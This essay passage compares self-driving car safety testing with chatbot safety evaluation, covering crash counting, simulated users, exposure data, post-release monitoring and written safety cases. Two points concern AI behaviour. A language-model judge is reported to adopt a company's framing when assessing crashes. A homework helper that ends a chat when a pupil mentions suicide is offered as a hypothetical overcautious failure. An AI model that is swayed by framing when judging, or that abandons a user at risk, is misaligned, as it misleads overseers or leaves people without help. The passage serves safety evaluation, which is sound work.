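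A crash is easier to recognize than harm from a conversation, but deciding which crashes to count still takes judgement. IIHS judged that a reasonable driver would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. In Jang's data, the share of crashes serious enough to count ranged from 12% to 36%, depending on the definition. Jang also used a language model to assess crashes from the companies' accounts. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the company's framing. A judge that reads a chatbot's confident, friendly replies could make a similar mistake, and there may be no physical damage or police report to correct it.

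Testing cars and testing chatbots differ more in timescale. Most traffic scenarios last a few seconds, and the car doesn't treat a pedestrian differently because of something that happened last month. A chatbot with memory might treat a user differently because of a conversation last month, and the harm may take weeks to appear.

Other road users react to a self-driving car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. A recording of traffic still stays roughly valid for the second or two before anyone reacts, whereas a recorded conversation may stop being valid as soon as the assistant gives an answer that differs from the recorded one, because the user would have replied differently too. Chatbot testers therefore rely much more on simulated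 users than car testers do on simulated drivers.

Self-driving cars can also be compared with human drivers. Waymo can say "82% fewer" because governments have counted human crashes and miles for decades. Nobody has a comparable rate for how often people in distress come to harm after talking to a friend, reading a web forum or talking to no one, so a chatbot's failure rate can't yet show whether it makes people safer or less safe than they would be without it.

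### Practices that carry over

A stated domain is useful even if users ignore it, provided the tests include what happens at its edge. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though the car wasn't qualified for motorways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping was the software's cautious option, but it was dangerous there. Ending the chat when a pupil mentions suicide would be a similar mistake for a homework helper. Testers should check how an assistant handles leaving its domain as well as how it behaves inside it.

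Exposure data would be easy for companies to provide. Waymo's rates can be calculated because it publishes its driverless mileage, which IIHS says other companies don't do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows why AI incident counts in general need exposure data. Its count of self-driving incidents rose very slightly over time, while incidents per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also rough, because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. For chatbots, a company could publish the number of active users and conversations for each model version, age group and country, so that reports of harm could be converted into rates.

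Monitoring after release also applies to chatbots, and the school bus case suggests that it should include reports of individual incidents as well as averages. Waymo's average was excellent and its fix was in place, but incident reports showed that a problem remained. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out a related weakness in the RAND calculation, which assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. That assumption fails more often for chatbots than for cars, since an update or a new memory feature can reach every user within days.

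A written safety case can set out the support for a claim even when the evidence is incomplete. For the claim "the assistant responds safely to teenagers who refuse outside help", the developer would list the tests, the assumption that simulated teenagers resemble real ones, and the findings that would disprove the claim. A reader could then see that the claim depends mostly on the assumption.

We can't yet use scenario frequencies or accelerated estimates of real-world failure rates to test across user histories. Both need a realistic model of how users behave over months, which requires long histories from people who have agreed to share them. Linking those histories to harm also requires asking the same people, over time, how they are doing.
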